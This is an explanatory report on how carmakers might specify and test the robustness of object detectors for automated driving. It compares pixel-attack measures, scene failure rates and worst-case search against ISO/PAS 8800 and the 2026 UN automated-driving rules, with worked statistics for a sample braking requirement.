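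The study would then test every detector on the same rendered scenes, with several levels each of fog, sun angle and object pose. Scoring each parameter separately would keep one impossible condition from pulling every result to zero, as motion blur did in the benchmark. A search for worst cases would have to run against each detector separately, as ImageNet-A illustrates. The study should also keep detectors with a middling mAP, because leaving them out could hide an inverse relationship like the ones Teney and colleagues found.

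The analysis would need to look within architectures as well as across them. If normally trained detectors form one cluster and adversarially trained ones another, the correlation across all models can be high even when pixel robustness predicts nothing within either cluster. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 85 independent models, and several copies of one architecture don't count as fully independent. Detecting a correlation of 0.5, which would be more useful to a buyer, takes only about 30.

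## Which robustness measure a driving requirement should cite

A carmaker that buys a detector has to state how robust the detector must be and how to check it. As of late 2026, the main standards and regulations largely leave the choice of measure to the carmaker.

### What the standards and regulations ask for

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), is the standard that deals most directly with AI in cars. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses in cars, and changes too fast, for the document to set detailed requirements that would keep the remaining risk acceptably low. It focuses instead on how a maker can build an assurance argument, a structured case that the AI in a particular vehicle is safe enough. It includes a clause on designing metrics and thresholds, another on defining the input space, and an annex of typical performance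 metrics. In ISO's August 2024 draft, the headings "robust learning" and "distributional shift" appeared in an informative annex, which gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO now lists the document as due for revision, so a later edition could be more specific.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends two older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers functions that can be unsafe even when nothing has broken, especially those that rely on sensors and algorithms for information about the car's surroundings. For example, ISO 21448 covers a detector that misses a car in fog while every part works normally.

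The UN adopted the newest rules, the first global regulations for fully automated driving, on 24 June 2026. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two forms with a shared technical core. One is a UN Regulation, number 185 according to the rule-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs (2026), that binds the countries applying it, such as EU members and Japan. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, a template that countries such as the United States and China can turn into national rules. Both cover systems that do all the driving within an operational design domain, including those that let the driver look away but may ask the driver to take over.

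Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives a date roughly a month away, while an AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The two dates may apply to the two forms of the rules.

Under these rules, a maker must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It does so through a safety case, a set of claims, arguments and evidence that an authority reviews. A March 2026 session report, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), describes the drafts as relying more on the safety case, the maker's safety management and on-road monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous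 Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the draft template prescribes no single performance metric. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, summarises the draft under six main topics, which include the maker's testing system but no robustness measure for perception.

The rules come closer to specifying a range of scenes than a pixel norm. Authorities audit whether the maker's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. An explanatory proposal from April 2026, on GlobalAutoRegs, links the scenarios for confirmatory tests to the operational design domain and the safety case. Makers may use simulation if their tools meet credibility criteria, and a June 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would also have them document each toolchain's scope and limitations.

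According to a recital on EUR-Lex, the EU's regulation on automated driving sets parameters for traffic scenarios and criteria for judging results from virtual tests. But a traffic scenario can specify how other vehicles move without specifying the height of the sun or the density of the fog.

Regulators may add more detail. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), UN experts planned to consider, in September 2026, a guidance document that includes advice on evidence. China has described a national regulation with more detailed provisions than the UN template. For now, a manufacturer has to choose a measure and defend it, and has four obvious ways to do so.

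### A pixel-norm figure alone

The simplest requirement would cite one pixel-norm figure, such as a minimum mAP under a 20-step PGD attack at 2/255. The best argument for it is that any laboratory could check it without a renderer.

However, this requirement can lead a buyer to choose the worse detector for the road. Jain and colleagues tuned one version of a detector on pixel attacks and then scene changes, and another in the reverse order. A buyer who compared only pixel mAP would choose the version that is 8.1 points worse on scene changes. The buyer would have no reason to suspect a problem, because that version leads by almost 70 points on pixel mAP, the only figure in the contract.

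Measured robustness also depends on the attack. Chen and colleagues found that random noise hurt their stop-sign detector more than Auto-PGD did, but that Auto-PGD caused larger errors in openpilot's distance estimates than any other attack they tried. A stop-sign detector could therefore meet a requirement based on Auto-PGD and still do badly with a noisy camera.

A supplier might improve the figure in a way that makes the car less safe. Chen and colleagues tried a defence that randomly alters each image before the network processes it, for example by resizing or padding it. For cars within 20 metres, this reduced openpilot's average error under Auto-PGD from 34.45 to 5.04 metres. But for cars 60 to 80 metres away, the defended network underestimated the distance by an average of 21 metres under Auto-PGD and 24 metres under random noise. The undefended network had almost no error under noise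 at that range, so the defence probably caused the underestimates. The defence would still improve the supplier's result under a requirement that tested only nearby cars under attack.

### A scene failure rate alone

A failure rate over stated scene parameters fits the regulations much better. The operational design domain supplies the parameter ranges, the result can be used directly in the safety case as evidence about foreseeable conditions, and engineers can see from a failed test which conditions to work on.

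The main weakness is that the rate depends on how often each condition appears in the test. Suppose dense fog makes up 2% of test scenes, and a detector fails in 4% of those and nowhere else. Its failure rate is 0.08%, so it passes a limit of 0.1%. In a region where dense fog makes up 20% of driving, the same detector would fail 0.8% of the time. More generally, if no combination of conditions is more than k times as common on the road as in the test, the failure rate on the road is at most k times the rate in the test. To use this rule to decide how much fog to put in the test, a buyer needs some idea of the local weather.

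A scene test can include deliberate attacks that change a surface, such as a sticker on a sign or a pattern painted on a car, because a tester can treat the change as a texture parameter and render it from different distances and angles. But a scene test doesn't cover attacks that change the image data after the camera has recorded it.

### One measure for each hazard

A requirement can also cite both measures and tie each to its own hazard. The scene failure rate would cover ordinary operating conditions, which ISO 21448 addresses. The pixel test would cover tampering with image data, which falls under vehicle cybersecurity, the subject of ISO/SAE 21434. The best reason to cite both is that the requirement works even if neither kind of robustness predicts the other. The detector has to pass both tests, so a good pixel score cannot compensate for failures in fog.

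The pixel budget is hard to justify. An attacker who can alter the data between the camera and the network doesn't have to stay within 8 grey levels and could replace the whole picture. Checking that the data came from the camera would help more against that attacker than a robust network would.

A small budget makes more sense when the attacker wants to avoid detection. CAP-Attack, one of the methods Chen and colleagues tested, changes only the part of the image that contains the car in front, adapts the change from frame to frame, and penalises large changes to make the attack harder to notice. It caused an average error of 29.62 metres in openpilot's distance estimates for cars within 20 metres. A useful requirement against this threat would specify the part of the image that the attacker can change, the budget, and the largest acceptable error in metres. An mAP averaged over general photographs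 would be a poor measure of robustness to this attack.

A maker that wants to prove robustness rather than test it with attacks could consult ISO/IEC 24029-2, which covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Current tools can certify large networks only against small perturbations, though, so the proof might not cover the attacks the maker is concerned about.

Separate robustness measures for separate hazards seem the best default. They take more work than a single figure, and the same network has to pass tests for both small pixel changes and scene changes, even though training for one can hurt the other. But using a single figure would hide that conflict without resolving it.

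### A pixel test as a cheap screen

Scene tests can be slow. Hamdi and colleagues needed 15 minutes per data point, and at that rate 3,000 data points would take 750 hours on one machine. A manufacturer with dozens of candidate networks might want to run pixel attacks first and test only the best half in the simulator.

Whether this is sensible depends on the correlation r between the pixel score and the scene score among those candidates. If both scores follow bell-shaped distributions, the share of the better half on scenes that the screen wrongly discards is

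1/2 − arcsin(r)/π.

| Correlation between pixel and scene scores | Share of the better half on scenes that the screen discards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 14% |

If robustness to small pixel changes doesn't correlate with robustness to scene changes, screening networks by the first is no better than keeping or discarding them at random. At a correlation of 0.3, the screen is only slightly better and could still discard the best candidate. Existing studies give no reason to assume a correlation of even 0.3 for detectors in changed scenes.

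A maker should use a pixel screen only after showing that its results correlate usefully with scene-test results for the model family and scene changes in question. The maker should repeat the check after changing the architecture or training method, since either change could break the correlation. It should also compare the screen with ordinary mAP, which takes even less computing time and may screen just as well. A network that passes the screen still has to pass the scene test. The screen's purpose is to save the maker computing time, so it has no obvious place in a requirement that a regulator or buyer will check.

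### Whether perception scores track driving failures

Each of these options measures perception, but the regulations concern what the car does. The link between the two can be loose, as a simple braking example shows. A car travels at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) towards a stopped car, which its detector could first report from 80 metres away. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs

v²/(2a) = 625/12 ≈ 52 metres

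to stop. That leaves 28 metres, or about 1.1 seconds, in which to notice the stopped car. With ten images a second, the detector has 11 chances.

If a detector misses the car in 10% of images and each miss is independent, the chance of missing it in all 11 images is one in a hundred billion. If the misses come from fog or an odd angle that lasts for the whole approach, the chance could be close to 10%. Two detectors could therefore have the same score on separate images and differ this much on the road. Scene changes tend to cause lasting misses because fog, for example, doesn't clear between one image and the next.

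In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco measured the effects of image changes at both levels. They collected 38 kinds of change from earlier research and kept 32, including noise, blur, synthetic fog, black patches and false colours. They applied each at five strengths, the highest set just below the point where they could no longer understand the scene themselves.

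At the component level, the segmentation network SegFormer labelled the pixels of Virtual KITTI images. At the system level, DAVE-2, a small network that converts camera images directly into steering and throttle commands, drove ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. The table shows SegFormer's average intersection over union (IoU) and the share of drives that DAVE-2 completed.

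| Image change | SegFormer, IoU | DAVE-2 in Udacity | DAVE-2 in Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark pixels over the image, made segmentation much worse but barely affected driving. Changes in contrast did not affect segmentation but stopped DAVE-2 from completing almost half of its drives in Donkey Car. Across the 31 changes with results at both levels (counting more and less colour saturation separately), the correlation between the published IoU and completion figures works out at 0.09 for Udacity and −0.15 for Donkey Car. An engineer using the segmentation scores to guess which changes would cause driving failures would have done no better than chance.

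A detector's score may still help predict the failures of a car that depends on that detector. SegFormer and DAVE-2 are different networks with different tasks, and DAVE-2 never receives SegFormer's labels. Even the results from the two simulators, which both used a version of DAVE-2, have a correlation of only 0.30. Lambertenghi and colleagues think this is partly because Udacity models wheel friction while Donkey Car moves the vehicle more directly. The mismatch between levels could therefore come from the networks, the tasks or the simulated cars. A direct test would place several detectors in the same driving system and compare their scores with the system's failures.

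Completing a drive is also a crude measure because it doesn't show how smoothly the car drove. With Gaussian noise, DAVE-2 still completed 86% of its drives in Udacity, but its jitter, which measures how quickly the car's position in the lane changes, rose from 2.83% to 44.8% on the drives it completed.

The two levels agreed better when Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained both networks on altered images and tested them in simulated weather. In fog, SegFormer's IoU rose from 0.365 to 0.520, and the share of roads that DAVE-2 completed rose from 14% to 57%. In rain, the IoU rose from 0.385 to 0.650 and the completed share from 42% to 78%. But both networks also improved in clear weather, and the retraining included new scenes and roads, so some of the gain may come from the extra data. (The largest reported gain, from 5% to 85% under a dark sky, probably contains a misprint, because the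 seven failures listed before retraining would put the first figure near 50%.)

The steering experiments by Ghalan and colleagues come closer to a direct test because the network they certified also drove the car. A limit like theirs, derived from the vehicle's tolerance, is more meaningful than a round number for mAP, even if it sometimes rejects a network that would have driven safely.

### A sample scene requirement

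A requirement for the braking example can be written the same way, with failures counted per approach instead of per image. All the limits in this sample are illustrative.

| Part of the requirement | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Situation | The test car approaches a stopped car in its lane at 25 metres per second, starting 80 metres away |
| Pose of the stopped car | Up to 30 degrees from the direction of the road, up to 0.5 metres from the centre of the lane |
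| Appearance | Car model and paint colour from a fixed list, in proportion to registrations |
| Sun | 5 to 60 degrees above the horizon, in any direction |
| Fog density β | 0 to 0.03 per metre |
| Failure | The detector does not find the car in three consecutive images before the gap shrinks to 55 metres. A find is a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box |
| Sampling | After the supplier delivers the final network, the tester draws 3,000 approaches independently, with every numerical parameter uniform over its range |
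| Pass | No failures, which gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% |

The 55 metres are the braking distance plus a 3-metre margin. The fog limit keeps the task fair, because even in the densest fog allowed, a car 55 metres away keeps 19% of its contrast and a person could still see it. The requirement should also name the renderer and its version, and the tester should compare a sample of the rendered images with photographs. A separate set of runs on an empty road would test for false detections.

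The 0.1% follows from the 3/N rule for a test without failures. More exactly, the chance of a clean result at a failure rate of p is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, and setting it equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.0998%.

If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

A supplier needs a detector that is much better than the limit to be fairly sure of passing. If the true failure rate is 0.05%, the chance of seeing no failures is 22%, and if it is 0.01%, the chance is 74%. The requirement could be made easier for a good detector to pass, at the same confidence, by allowing one failure in about 4,750 approaches or two in about 6,300, as long as the tester sets the number of approaches and allowed failures before testing.

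Repeated attempts weaken the test. A detector with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing once, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten attempts with fresh samples. The contract should limit the number of attempts or demand a larger sample after each failed attempt.

The approaches also have to be independent. Suppose a supplier cuts 3,000 approaches from 30 long simulated drives, and the fog, sun and stopped car stay the same throughout each drive. If the detector either succeeds on every approach in a drive or fails on every one, the test contains only 30 independent results and supports a limit of 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

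The 0.1% limit applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. About 300 of the 3,000 approaches fall in the densest tenth of the fog range, so a clean result supports a limit of about 1% for those conditions alone. Only about 30 of these also fall in the lowest tenth of sun heights, and for them the limit is again 9.5%. A buyer who worries about low sun in dense fog should ask for 3,000 approaches in that combination. A buyer with four such conditions who wants 95% confidence in all four results together needs about 4,400 approaches in each.

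A rate of 0.1% may not be low enough. If each of a million cars met a stopped car like this once a year, that rate would mean 1,000 failures a year, unless radar or another system prevented them. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about 3 million approaches without a failure. To satisfy the UN benchmark, the maker would also need to know how often a competent and careful driver fails to notice the stopped car in the same conditions, which can't be learned from simulating the detector.

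### A worst-case requirement

A worst-case version would drop the failure rate and require the detector to find the car in every approach within the stated ranges. Nobody would have to agree on how common fog is, but random sampling can't show that a detector meets this requirement. If the detector fails in 0.02% of the range, there is a 55% chance that none of the 3,000 sampled approaches will reveal it.

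The tester would have to search for failures instead. The requirement might let a search algorithm run up to 50,000 simulated approaches against the supplier's own detector to find a failure. It must specify both the search method and how much searching is done, or a supplier could pass by searching badly.

Taken literally, the demand would probably reject every detector, since some combination of paint, sun and fog will usually make even a good one fail. A more practical requirement would have the supplier report every failure the search finds and, for each one, show that the complete vehicle still stops in time, retrain the detector, or exclude the conditions from the operational design domain. The failure-rate requirement would then limit how often the detector fails across the sampled conditions, and the search would expose rare failures that random sampling is likely to miss.

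A proof over the whole range would be better than a search, but the driving networks with such proofs for fog or low sun are still small and only output steering. For now, a worst-case requirement for a full detector has to rely on search.
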